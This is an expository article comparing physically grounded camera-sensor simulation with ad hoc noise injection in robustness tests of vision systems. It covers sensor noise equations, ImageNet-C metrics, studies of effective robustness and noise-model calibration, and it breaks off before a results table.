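# Physically grounded simulation and ad hoc noise injection in robustness tests of vision systems

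## How a camera forms an image and two ways to degrade it

A computer vision system takes in an image and returns a prediction about it, such as a label for the main object or boxes around pedestrians. A robustness test measures how much worse those predictions become when the image is degraded. Testers can't get bad weather, failing cameras and radiation on demand, so they usually take clean pictures and degrade them by computer. One way is to alter the finished picture with a convenient formula, for instance by adding a random number to every pixel. The other is to calculate what a camera would have recorded, using a model of the light, the lens, the sensor and whatever disturbs them.

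Ad hoc noise injection takes one line of code and no knowledge of the camera, while physically grounded simulation needs measured parameters and sometimes hours of computing per image. Whether simulation is worth the extra work depends considerably on where in the camera a disturbance enters and how later stages alter it.

### From light to a digital value

Light from a scene passes through the lens and then through a colour filter array, a mosaic of red, green and blue filters with one over each pixel. Each filter covers a photodiode, a piece of silicon in which arriving photons free electrons. The quantum efficiency is the fraction of arriving photons that free an electron. The pixel collects electrons until the exposure ends. A capacitor then turns the charge into a voltage, an amplifier raises the voltage, and an analogue-to-digital converter rounds the result to a whole number. *Noise-Aware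 Merging of High Dynamic Range Image Stacks without Camera Calibration* (2020) describes this sequence and the RAW image it produces, which contains the sensor's digital values before the camera processes them into a finished picture.

EMVA (2021), the European Machine Vision Association, sets out the same chain in its standard for measuring cameras. For a sensor that responds linearly, a single number K, the system gain, converts electrons into digital values. With the sources of randomness and the limits of the hardware added, the value y of one pixel is

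$$y = \operatorname{round}\bigl(K\,[\min(N_s + N_d,\;W) + r] + b\bigr)$$

$$N_s \sim \mathrm{Poisson}(\eta p), \qquad N_d \sim \mathrm{Poisson}(Dt), \qquad r \sim \mathrm{Normal}(0, \sigma_r^2)$$

and the converter cuts y off at the top of its scale.

The signal N_s is the number of electrons that light frees when an average of p photons arrive and the quantum efficiency is η. Photons arrive independently, so this number varies between exposures even if the scene stays the same. It follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. This variation is called shot noise, and *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) notes that even a perfect sensor cannot avoid it.

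N_d is the number of dark-current electrons, which a pixel collects even without light. Heat and defects in the silicon free these electrons at a rate D over an exposure of t seconds. They collect in the same place as the signal electrons, so the readout measures only their total. A pixel with an abnormally high D is called a hot pixel. Radiation damage often produces hot pixels, and they persist from frame to frame.

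W is the well capacity, the largest number of electrons a pixel can hold. Once a pixel reaches this limit, it is saturated and more light doesn't change its output. *Sensor parameters* (2025), a chapter of an online textbook, shows a real sensor that levels off at about 70,000 electrons. The remaining terms are small. The read noise, r, is added by the circuitry as it measures the charge, and b is a constant offset. Rounding adds quantisation noise. Pixels also differ slightly in gain and dark level, and engineers call these differences fixed-pattern noise because they repeat in every exposure.

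A dim pixel that collects 100 signal electrons on average has shot noise of √100 = 10 electrons. *Sensor parameters* quotes a dark current of 78 electrons per second for one discontinued sensor at 21 °C, which adds 2.34 electrons in a 0.03-second exposure. This example assumes read noise of 3 electrons and uses the gain that Lyu, Goossens and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of Physics-Based Image Systems Simulation With 3-D Scenes*, measured on a Google Pixel 4a phone, 0.1677 digital values per electron, with an offset of 64. One digital step then spans about 6 electrons, and rounding adds an error of about 1.7 electrons. The noise sources are independent, so their variances add to 100 + 2.34 + 9 + 3 ≈ 114, which gives total noise of 10.7 electrons. The pixel's digital value is about 81 ± 1.8, and shot noise accounts for almost nine tenths of the variance.

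With 25 times as much light, the same pixel collects 2,500 electrons. Shot noise rises to 50 electrons, and the reading becomes roughly 484, give or take 8.4. The noise is almost five times as large, but it falls from 11% of the signal to 2%. A formula that adds noise with the same spread to every RAW pixel doesn't reproduce this change with brightness.

### From RAW values to a finished picture

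Each pixel measures only one colour, so the camera's software first estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels (demosaicing). Denoising then smooths out random variation, a tone curve brightens the shadows, and compression discards fine detail to save space. *VisionSIM* (Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026), a simulator of the sensors that robots carry, provides a basic version of each step to run after its sensor model.

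Demosaicing and denoising spread one pixel's error over its neighbours. The linear EMVA standard assumes that noise is independent from pixel to pixel, and it lists demosaicing, denoising and sharpening among the operations that break this assumption. So the noise in neighbouring pixels of a finished picture tends to be correlated.

The tone curve changes the size of the noise. If the digital scale ends at 1,023 and the curve raises the signal to the power 1/2.2, a common choice, the dim pixel from the example lands at about 41 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, with noise of 1.9. The bright one lands at about 175, with noise of 1.6. The fivefold difference in noise is gone because a power close to one half roughly cancels the growth of shot noise with light. Noise of uniform strength therefore approximates the noise in a finished picture better than the noise in RAW data, though it still lacks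 the grain.

### Degrees of physical grounding

Ad hoc noise injection means changing a test image with a convenient formula, such as Gaussian noise, whose form and strength are not based on a particular camera or environment. A corruption benchmark applies a fixed set of such changes to a standard test set at several severities. ImageNet-C, which established the format, uses five severities for each change. Physically grounded simulation means computing the degraded image from a model of the process that causes the degradation, using measurable parameters. Jungerman and colleagues make a similar distinction between their sensor models and generic Gaussian noise on an idealised image. A range of methods falls between the two.

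Random noise added to a finished picture has the least physical grounding. *RoHOI* (2025), a benchmark for systems that detect how people interact with objects, includes Gaussian noise, shot noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. *RoHOI* attributes each type to a hardware cause, such as heat, photon counting or a malfunctioning sensor, but makes the Gaussian and shot noise more severe by increasing a parameter. Naming a hardware cause does not make the noise physically accurate. Shot noise, for example, follows a Poisson distribution, which is the right form for electron counts, but the values in a finished photograph are not electron counts.

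A hand-made imitation copies the look of a particular artefact. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) takes this approach for a spacecraft navigating near a comet. The scene and the camera's position are realistic, but the user chooses the strength of the Gaussian filter that blurs the image and defines the textures that the rendering program uses to draw solar flares and glare.

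A calibrated camera model replaces such choices with measurements from one camera. To find the Pixel 4a's gain, Lyu and colleagues used an integrating sphere, a device that produces even light, and took 1,500 pixel values from 15 exposures. Shot noise makes the variance of those values proportional to their mean, so the ratio of the two gives the gain after a correction for differences between pixels. Their result was within 1.8% of the manufacturer's figure. The slowest part of their simulation was tracing light through the scene, which took 15 hours on a 40-core processor for one box with a few objects in it.

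Calibrated models differ in which noise sources they include. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) lists three common recipes: shot and read noise alone, those two plus noise shared by whole rows of pixels, and all of these plus quantisation. What a model can leave out depends on its use. *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* folds dark current into read noise, on the grounds that recent cameras have little of it. This is sensible for night photography, but for a sensor with radiation damage, where dark current rises in some pixels and not in others, it would remove the effect being tested.

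The most physically detailed method is radiation transport simulation, in which a Monte Carlo program follows individual particles through the camera and its sensor and draws their collisions and energy losses at random from known probabilities. *Multimodal learning enables instant ionizing radiation alerts on unmodified mobile phones* (2025) reports such a simulation of a phone's sensor with Allpix Squared, a program from the physics laboratory CERN built on the particle-transport toolkit Geant4. When the researchers varied the number of source particles from 100,000 to 10 million, the number of bright blotches in the image rose in proportion to the strength of the source.

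A track is the group of neighbouring pixels that one particle brightens in one exposure. *Development of a cosmic ray detector using CMOS sensors embedded in smartphones* (2026) describes tracks in consumer cameras as compact clusters or short streaks on otherwise dark frames. Many are faint dots or thin lines barely above the noise, but particles that deposit a lot of energy leave much brighter ones. In the pixel equation, a particle adds a burst of electrons to several neighbouring pixels before amplification, rounding and demosaicing. Radiation damage raises D in particular pixels for every later frame. Gaussian noise applied to the finished picture adds a small independent error to every pixel and leaves both of these terms unchanged.

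Adding more physics to a simulation does not guarantee a more accurate image. Jungerman and colleagues say users can add lens aberrations and fixed-pattern noise to the model of a conventional camera in their paper, so hot pixels appear only if a user adds them. Simulator misspecification is an error or gap in how a simulator models the scene or camera, and it can spoil a test just as a badly chosen formula can.

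### How a simple test can mislead

A robustness test compares a system's score on clean images with its score on degraded copies of them. The drop in score measures how that degradation affects that system. Using the drop to predict performance in the field assumes that the degradation in the test resembles the degradation in the field in the respects that matter to the system. When this assumption is false, the test can mislead in four ways.

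A simple test can miss an error that a vision system makes under real or physically simulated degradation. Such an error counts as a missed failure here only if the two degradations have matched strength, meaning that the tester has set them equal on a stated measure, such as mean squared pixel error. Without that condition the comparison means almost nothing, since almost any degradation will defeat a detector once it is strong enough.

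Claims of missed failures are common but usually don't meet this definition. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) classify degradations by their cause in the camera and their visible effect. They argue that a detector that works under a benchmark's Gaussian blur may still fail under motion blur or defocus, even though the pictures look similar. They also tested the object detector YOLOv10-m on 59 kinds of degradation, 16 of which imitated real camera or system faults. The imitated faults caused abrupt failures that conventional benchmark corruptions represent poorly. But each degradation ran at its own built-in severities, so the result makes missed failures plausible without demonstrating one. *AegisBench* (2026), an audit of person detection for aerial search and rescue, cites a similar finding from an earlier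 benchmark, 3D Common Corruptions, where corruptions based on the scene's geometry exposed failures that flat image filters missed.

The opposite mistake is to report a failure that does not occur in use. Becker and colleagues give the example of elastic transform, a benchmark corruption that warps the picture but leaves the correct answers where they were, so a detector that finds a displaced object in its new position can be marked wrong. Corruption that is too strong also produces false alarms. For the mildest Gaussian noise of the ImageNet-C type, they measured a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.3 decibels (mean squared error on a logarithmic scale, where lower means worse). That corresponds to a typical error of about 20 levels out of 255, ten times the noise of the dim pixel worked out above. A camera in near darkness at high gain may well be that noisy, but one in daylight should not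 be.

A simple test can also rank models wrongly. Suppose detector A loses 5 points under Gaussian noise and detector B loses 10, but B loses fewer than A when particle tracks cross the image. An engineer who relies on the Gaussian test will install the worse detector on a spacecraft or a reactor robot, even though both scores were accurate for Gaussian noise.

Finally, a test can identify the right failure but misstate the severity at which it begins. Becker and colleagues found that level 3 could be barely measurable in one implementation and severe in another. Even among corruptions of the ImageNet-C type, level 3 corresponded to 26.7 decibels for JPEG compression and 15.8 for Gaussian noise, roughly a twelvefold difference in mean squared error. Exposure time and particles per exposure also have physical units, unlike a level from 1 to 5, so an engineer can compare a threshold in those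 units with the conditions in which a camera will operate.

Which of these errors matters depends on the decision. A tester choosing between two detectors needs only the right ranking, even if the severity is wrong, but certifying a single detector for a known radiation environment requires the threshold.

### The question and the evidence

The main question is whether physically grounded simulation finds failures that ad hoc noise injection misses when the two are matched in strength. Six kinds of evidence help answer it, some more directly than others.

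Correlations across many models show whether scores under simple corruptions predict scores under real degradation. Comparisons of simulation with measurement show whether a model reproduces the noise or tracks of an actual sensor. A useful model must do this, but the match doesn't show how a detector will respond. Theory can explain why two kinds of noise with equal mean squared error might affect a neural network differently. Irradiation experiments expose real cameras to real particles. Controlled comparisons test the same vision system under both kinds of degradation at matched strength, and they come closest to answering the question. Tests of simulators against real images check whether the failures found in simulation also happen outside it. Controlled comparisons are missing for radiation, so work on optics, low light and driving has to substitute for them.

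## Corruption benchmarks and what their scores predict

Robustness scores are comparable between models only if testers apply the same degradations to the same pictures. ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), gave researchers a common set for image classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruptions, at five severities each, to all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. This produced 75 versions of the test set, or 3.75 million images. Two later studies used ImageNet-C to test whether scores on simple corruptions predict how well models handle new photographs.

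### The noise formulas

The 15 corruptions fall into four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness) and digital (changes in contrast, elastic warping, pixelation and JPEG compression). Some corruptions also vary at random within a severity level, so every fog cloud is different. Hendrycks and Dietterich stored the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise has also lost a little detail to compression.

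Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions in ImageNet-C, because doing so makes a network look more robust than it is. They supplied four others for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation. Later papers that count 19 corruptions include these four.

YAMLE, a machine-learning library, contains code adapted from the benchmark's own. In this code x is one colour value of the finished picture, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and "clip" cuts off any result below 0 or above 1. The three kinds of noise are

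$$\text{Gaussian:}\quad x' = \operatorname{clip}(x + \sigma n), \qquad n \sim \mathrm{Normal}(0,1)$$

$$\text{Shot:}\quad x' = \operatorname{clip}(k/c), \qquad k \sim \mathrm{Poisson}(cx)$$

$$\text{Impulse:}\quad x' = \begin{cases} x & \text{with probability } 1-p \\ 0 & \text{with probability } p/2 \\ 1 & \text{with probability } p/2 \end{cases}$$

The table gives the settings for full-size pictures. It also gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio that Becker and colleagues measured for the same corruptions on COCO, a standard set of photographs for object detection. A lower ratio means more distortion.

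| Severity | Gaussian σ | Shot c | Impulse p | Gaussian (dB) | Shot (dB) | Impulse (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 60 | 0.03 | 22.3 | 22.1 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 25 | 0.06 | 19.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 12 | 0.09 | 15.8 | 15.6 | 15.2 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 5 | 0.17 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.27 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 10.4 |

Without clipping, the mean squared error of Gaussian noise would be σ² and the peak signal-to-noise ratio would be −20 log₁₀ σ. At severity 1 this gives 21.9 dB, close to the measured value. At severity 5 it gives 8.4 dB, but Becker and colleagues measured 10.6 dB. The measured ratio is higher because many pixel values are clipped to black or white at that strength, which removes part of the error. Clipping also makes the noise lopsided, since a black area can only get brighter. At severity 5 it brightens by almost 40 levels out of 255 on average.

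In the shot-noise formula, c is the average photon count for a pure white value. A white value is therefore as noisy as a count of 12 photons at severity 3, and a count of only three at severity 5. The two camera pixels worked out in the previous section had values of 41 and 175 in the finished picture, with noise of 1.9 and 1.6. Even at its mildest setting, the shot-noise corruption gives those values noise of about 13 and 27. This is much too strong for those pixels, and it roughly doubles from the dim pixel to the bright one, whereas the tone curve left the camera's noise slightly lower in the bright one.

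Impulse noise comes closest to radiation damage, since it changes scattered values drastically and leaves the rest unchanged. At severity 3 it replaces 9% of the colour values, so about a quarter of all pixels have at least one wrong colour value. But half of the replaced values turn dark, while hot pixels and particle tracks only brighten the image. Impulse noise also affects each colour value independently, so it doesn't reproduce the clusters of errors that particle tracks cause and that demosaicing creates around hot pixels.

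### Mean corruption error

Corruptions differ in difficulty, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For classifier f and corruption c, with E the share of images that a network labels wrongly at severity s, the corruption error is

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this figure over the 15 corruptions. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

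Suppose a classifier's error rates at the five severities of Gaussian noise are 45%, 55%, 70%, 85% and 95%, which add up to 350%. *VITA* (2022), a paper on training classifiers for unfamiliar images, lists AlexNet's average error under Gaussian noise as 88.6%, or 443% over five severities. The classifier's corruption error is its total divided by AlexNet's, 350/443, or 79%. ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, had a corruption error of 80% for Gaussian noise and a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7% across all corruption types.

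Dividing a model's error by AlexNet's makes it easier to average results across corruptions, but it can obscure how often the model fails. ResNet-50 has similar corruption errors for Gaussian noise (80%) and JPEG compression (77%). But AlexNet's average error under JPEG compression was only 60.7%, lower than under Gaussian noise. Multiplying ResNet-50's scores by AlexNet's errors shows that ResNet-50 mislabels about 71% of the noisy images and 47% of the compressed ones. An engineer who wants to know how often a system will fail needs these raw errors.

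A low mCE may also reflect only good performance on clean images, so Hendrycks and Dietterich define a relative version that first subtracts each network's clean error. ResNet-50 gets 23.9% of clean images wrong and AlexNet 43.5%. Under Gaussian noise ResNet-50 still makes fewer errors than AlexNet, but its error rises by about 47 points and AlexNet's by about 45, which gives ResNet-50 a relative corruption error of 104%. Over all 15 corruptions its relative figure is 105.0%, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two designs. Some other networks did improve. ResNeXt-50, with a clean error of 22.9%, had an mCE of 68.2% and a relative figure of 88.6%.

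### Severity levels and measured distortion

Hendrycks and Dietterich say they use five severity levels because real corruptions vary in intensity and a wide range makes the test comprehensive. Their description of the design doesn't tie any level to an exposure time, an amount of light or a type of camera. The code in YAMLE also changes the settings with image size. For images 32 pixels wide, Gaussian noise runs from σ = 0.04 to 0.10 and shot noise from c = 500 to 50. The strongest Gaussian noise for these small images falls between severities 1 and 2 for full-size images, and the strongest shot noise is only slightly stronger than full-size severity 1.

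Small pictures probably get weaker noise at the same severity level because they have less detail to spare, and the noise used on larger pictures would make them unrecognisable. This is a sensible way to keep a classification test at a useful difficulty, but it means that severity 3 is only a level within the test and can't be converted into the state of a sensor.

Becker and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in 2026. They kept every existing setting and measured how far each one moves an image from the clean original, without trying to put all corruptions on one scale. They used the peak signal-to-noise ratio, the structural similarity index and LPIPS, which compares a neural network's responses to the two images and gives higher values for larger differences.

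Measured by pixel error, some corruptions do not get steadily stronger as severity increases. Frost causes less error at severity 4 than at severity 3, and the error from elastic warping falls by about three quarters between severities 2 and 3. The three types of noise match each other much more closely, differing by at most 0.6 dB at severity 3.

Two corruptions can match on one measure and differ on another. Gaussian noise at severity 2 and JPEG compression at severity 5 have almost the same LPIPS (0.419 and 0.416), but the noise has 3.4 times the mean squared error. Fog at severity 3 has more than twice the mean squared error of Gaussian noise at the same severity, but it is the smaller change by LPIPS (0.311 against 0.513). A claim that physical simulation finds failures at matched strength can therefore depend on which measure the tester matched. Becker and colleagues treat all three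 measures as descriptions of the image and do not claim that they predict how hard a task becomes.

Two kinds of noise with nearly equal pixel error may affect the same model differently, even when neither is physically simulated. *SwordBench* (2026) compares methods for adjusting the internal representations of vision models. It includes tests on ImageNet-C of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images paired with captions. CLIP's accuracy drops visibly from severity 3 under Gaussian noise but only from severity 4 under shot noise. On Becker and colleagues' photographs, these two corruptions have nearly the same pixel error at severity 3, 15.8 and 15.6 dB. The comparison is loose, because the images differ and the drops in accuracy were judged by eye from a heat map.

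*SwordBench* leaves out severity 5 because the corruption often hides the object. A classifier's mistakes at that level may be poor evidence of its robustness, since the image may no longer contain the information needed for the correct answer. The standard mCE still gives severity 5 the same weight as the other levels.

### Reasons to use a simple benchmark

Labels are the expensive part of a test set, and corrupted copies of an image can keep the original's labels. Becker and colleagues applied 59 degradations at five levels to 5,000 photographs, which produced almost 1.5 million test images without new annotation. The exception is elastic warping, which moves the objects. An irradiation experiment needs a radiation source, an expendable camera and a new set of labelled images, and it produces far fewer pictures.

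A formula with published settings also makes the test repeatable. Two laboratories that run the same classifier on the stored ImageNet-C files should get nearly the same score, and they can compare it with results going back to 2019. Becker and colleagues could test detectors of different designs, including YOLO11 and the transformer-based RT-DETR, on exactly the same damaged pictures. A tester who photographs real scenes in bad conditions has to consider whether the light changed between runs.

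Simple noise is also easy to extend to higher severities. *ConwayNet* (2026) tests networks in which neighbouring units suppress one another, using small images with Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. It adds severities 6 to 9 to the usual five, so that the accuracy curves continue towards pure noise. These units raised accuracy under noise by double digits on a shallow network. The gain was equally large on a graph-based network, except under shot noise. A developer who tested only Gaussian noise would have missed this exception, which is one reason to run several corruptions even when their strengths are similar.

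These are good reasons to use corruptions during development, when a researcher may compare dozens of versions of a network in a week. They don't establish whether the version that scores best on corrupted images would also score best on unaltered ones.

### Effective robustness

By 2020, researchers had found many ways to raise scores on corrupted images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether these gains carried over to new photographs. They ran 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions, including 38 corruptions and seven natural shifts. They use "natural shift" to mean a change between two sets of unmodified images, such as a difference in how the images were collected.

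Better classifiers tend to do better on every test set, so a raw comparison would show a strong relation between almost any two tests. To remove this effect, Taori and colleagues first worked out what accuracy to expect on the shifted images from a classifier's accuracy on the standard ones. They fitted a straight line to 78 networks with no special robustness training, after putting both accuracies on a logit scale, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy. If β is the fitted relation, the effective robustness of a classifier f is

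$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one.

In an example from the paper, one classifier's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on shifted images, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on the shifted images. Suppose that ordinary classifiers starting at 80% and 90% usually reach 70% and 82% on those images (the last two figures are invented). The first classifier then has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second has −6.

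The main natural test was ImageNetV2, whose creators repeated the original procedure for collecting ImageNet photographs. Among ordinary networks, accuracy on the standard images predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Among the remaining networks, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation. For adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes computed to fool a particular network, the correlation was −0.05.

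The correlation may be this low partly because the classifiers differed little in effective robustness. Among the more accurate ones, even the best gained only 1 or 2 points across the four shifts of this kind, and the largest improvement on ImageNetV2 was a reduction in the accuracy drop from 8.6 points to 7.5. With differences this small, chance variation in the test images weakens any correlation. The correlation was also calculated from an average over many corruptions. Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were more predictive, though networks trained on them showed no substantial gain on the new photographs.

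Results were better on other natural shifts. On two sets of neighbouring video frames, where a classifier has to give consistent answers, networks trained against adversarial attacks had average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points. Many of them were less accurate overall, however. Their accuracy on the difficult frames was 8.5 points lower on one video set and 0.7 points lower on the other than that of the same networks without adversarial training. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, a network trained on two families of synthetic image changes had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Training on synthetic changes can evidently improve robustness to some natural shifts, even if a network's average score on such changes is a poor predictor of its performance on ImageNetV2.

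The classifiers in this study range from AlexNet to networks of about 2020. Training on larger and more varied collections of images was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts. Models such as CLIP train on far more varied data than ImageNet, so the correlation of 0.24 need not hold for them.

### Choosing corruptions that predict better

A poor average score might also result from the choice of corruptions. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, noted that a benchmark with many similar corruptions gives extra weight to whatever those corruptions have in common. They tried to select a more balanced set from 40 candidates.

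The overlap score measures how much two corruptions test the same weakness. It compares three networks, one trained on the first corruption, one on the second, and one on clean images only. Noise and blur, for example, overlap if training on noise helps almost as much against blur as training on blur does, and the reverse also holds. Suppose the clean network keeps 40% of its accuracy under blur, the blur-trained network keeps 80%, and the noise-trained network keeps 60%. Training on noise then gives half the gain that training on blur gives. The score is the average of this fraction and the corresponding fraction for performance under noise, with a negative result counted as zero.

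Laugros and colleagues grouped the candidates into six categories by their pattern of overlap scores. Five have a fairly clear visual meaning: spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions. They checked the grouping on 21 existing classifiers by correlating the losses in accuracy under each pair of corruptions. The mean correlation was 0.67 within categories and 0.10 between them. A classifier's robustness to Gaussian noise is therefore a good guide to its robustness to similar fine-grained noise, but almost no guide to its robustness to colour changes.

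They then generated thousands of benchmarks at random from these categories and compared each with five natural test sets. For benchmarks of six corruptions, the average correlation with the natural losses was 0.668 when the corruptions came from two categories and 0.716 when they came from all six. With 18 corruptions, three from each category, the average rose to 0.748. Among benchmarks of 12 corruptions, the average fell from 0.740 when every category had two members to 0.680 when the categories were most unequally represented.

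For comparison, Laugros and colleagues used ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, which measures how often a classifier's prediction changes over a sequence of slightly altered images. The two averaged between 0.65 and 0.70. Both did better than the new selections on ImageNetV2, reaching 0.86 and 0.92 against 0.785. Laugros and colleagues had no explanation for this exception.

These correlations are much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy between clean and degraded images, without subtracting the drop expected from a classifier's clean accuracy. They state that their classifiers had comparable clean accuracies, but their list includes ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, whose clean errors Hendrycks and Dietterich had measured at 30.2% and 23.9%, as well as much larger networks trained on extra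 data. Differences in overall quality probably explain part of the correlation, and perhaps most of it on ImageNetV2, where clean accuracy alone is such a good predictor.

The sample is also small. With 21 classifiers, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.47 to 0.89 if the classifiers are independent. Several are variants of the same network, so the interval should be wider. Comparisons between benchmarks are less uncertain because they use the same classifiers each time, and covering more categories helped on all five natural test sets. The advice to include corruptions from different categories is therefore better supported than the exact gain over ImageNet-C.

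### Changes of content and changes of the sensor

Almost all the shifts that these studies call natural are changes in what the pictures show. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs of the same kinds of object as ImageNet, and ObjectNet shows household objects from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch replace photographs with artworks and drawings, and ImageNet-A consists of images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Cameras also varied between these collections, but none of the comparisons changes the sensor while holding the scene fixed.

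A classifier's weak performance on sketches is poor evidence against a Gaussian noise test, because there is little reason to expect added noise to predict whether a network can recognise a chair seen from below. Likewise, even if a benchmark predicts performance on sketches very well, that does not show it can predict performance when the sensor has 5,000 hot pixels. To isolate the sensor's effect, an experimenter has to photograph the same pictures repeatedly, changing only the exposure, the gain or the radiation dose.

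The closest evidence in these papers concerns blur. Laugros and colleagues cite earlier work in which robustness to synthetic blur was highly predictive of robustness to real blurred photographs. The synthetic and real corruptions were of the same type, and the result suggests that an ad hoc test can be useful without a model of the camera. Becker and colleagues warn that one kind of blur may not substitute for another. Their warning still applies to individual detectors, because a high correlation across a group of models allows exceptions.

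Even a perfect correlation would not rule out missed failures. Suppose three detectors lose 2, 4 and 6 points of accuracy under Gaussian noise, and 20, 40 and 60 points under particle tracks with the same mean squared error. The correlation is exactly 1, and the Gaussian test correctly identifies the most robust detector, but it understates the losses tenfold, which a correlation coefficient does not measure.

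The overlap score of Laugros and colleagues could help show whether robustness to Gaussian noise predicts robustness to radiation. An experimenter would train one network on simulated particle tracks and another on Gaussian noise, then measure how much each kind of training helps against the other corruption. A high score would suggest that both corruptions expose the same weakness, so developers could use Gaussian noise instead of tracks to compare models. If the score were near zero, good results under Gaussian noise would be little evidence of robustness to tracks, even if many severities were tested.

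## Camera models calibrated on measured noise

A tester calibrates a camera model by photographing a blank wall and darkness with the camera to be modeled, then measuring the noise in the photographs. The tester can then add noise with the same statistics to clean images and state its strength in electrons.

### Measuring gain, read noise and dark current

Wei, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography*, extend the 2020 paper on low-light noise cited earlier. They photographed white paper on an evenly lit wall, with the lens focused on infinity to reduce unevenness. Every pixel in such a picture, called a flat field, should receive the same light, so differences between pixels are mostly noise. They also took bias frames in a dark room, with the lens capped and the shortest possible exposure. These contain electronic noise and almost no dark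 current. Dark frames, which are longer exposures with the cap on, also contain dark current.

Shot noise reveals the gain, as it did for the Pixel 4a. If S is the mean signal in digital values, after subtraction of the offset, the pixel has collected S/K electrons on average. The variance of that count is also S/K. Conversion to digital values multiplies the variance by K², so

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = K S + \sigma_0^2$$

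where σ₀² is the variance of the noise that remains in darkness. A plot of variance against mean is a straight line with slope K. Wei and colleagues found that measurements from three cameras fitted such lines almost perfectly.

Suppose flat fields at four brightness levels have mean signals of 100, 200, 400 and 800, with variances of 54, 104, 204 and 404. Each extra 100 in the mean adds 50 to the variance, so the gain is 0.5 digital values per electron. At zero signal, the same trend gives a variance of 4, so the noise in darkness is 2 digital values, or 4 electrons. Bias frames should give the same figure.

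For dark current, suppose the mean of the capped frames rises from 64 at the shortest exposure to 84 at one second. At 0.5 digital values per electron, the extra 20 values correspond to 40 electrons, so the dark current is 40 electrons per second. Some cameras subtract the average dark level before saving the file, which hides this rise. The variance still rises from 4 to 14, because 40 electrons add 40 × 0.5² = 10.

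Differences in sensitivity between pixels can distort the measurement. Differences of 1% spread the values in the brightest flat field by 8, which adds 64 to its variance, but they add only 1 to the variance of the dimmest, so the slope between those two points is 0.59 instead of 0.5. Testers avoid this error by taking two flat fields at each brightness and subtracting one from the other. The fixed differences cancel, and half the variance of the result is the variance of the random noise.

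### From measurements to a noisy picture

To imitate a dark scene, Wei and colleagues divide a clean RAW image by a factor between 100 and 300, add noise, and multiply by the same factor to restore the brightness. With the camera above and a factor of 100, a pixel with a signal of 1,000 drops to 10 digital values, or 20 electrons. Shot noise contributes a variance of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the electronics contribute 4, so the total noise has a standard deviation of √9 = 3 digital values. After brightening, the pixel reads 1,000 ± 300.

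The source photograph already contains noise, which matters when the change in brightness is small. If the tester halves the light, the photograph's noise variance falls from 504 to 126, but a real exposure at that level would have a variance of 254. The simulator should add only the missing 128, because adding the full 254 would make the variance 50% too large. *Rawgment* (2022), a method for producing training images, takes the existing noise into account for this reason.

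### Stripes, outliers and fixed patterns

Real sensor noise differs from independent Gaussian noise in several ways. The readout circuit can shift a whole row of pixels up or down, which produces horizontal stripes. Wei and colleagues measured this row noise by averaging each row of a bias frame, and the averages followed a normal distribution. Suppose row noise contributes 0.25 to the total variance of 9 in the dark pixel above. This is under 3% of the variance, but it gives the row offsets a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaged over a row of 4,000 pixels, the independent noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.05, so the row offsets vary about ten times as much.

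Read noise also has heavy tails, so extreme values occur more often than in a Gaussian distribution. With Gaussian noise, only about a dozen pixels in a 20-megapixel frame would lie more than five standard deviations from the mean. Wei and colleagues attribute the additional extreme values to defects that randomly capture and release electrons, or to spikes of dark current. They fitted a Tukey lambda distribution, which has a parameter for the weight of the tails. In one example, this raised the goodness of fit, R², from 0.886 to 0.972.

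They also found a colour bias, a difference in average dark level between the red, green and blue pixels. After brightening by a factor of 100, even a bias of half a digital value becomes a visible tint. Quantisation adds a variance of only 1/12.

Wei and colleagues tested which components matter by training the same denoising network on increasingly detailed synthetic noise and evaluating it on real dark photographs from a Sony camera. The table shows the peak signal-to-noise ratio of the cleaned pictures, where higher is better.

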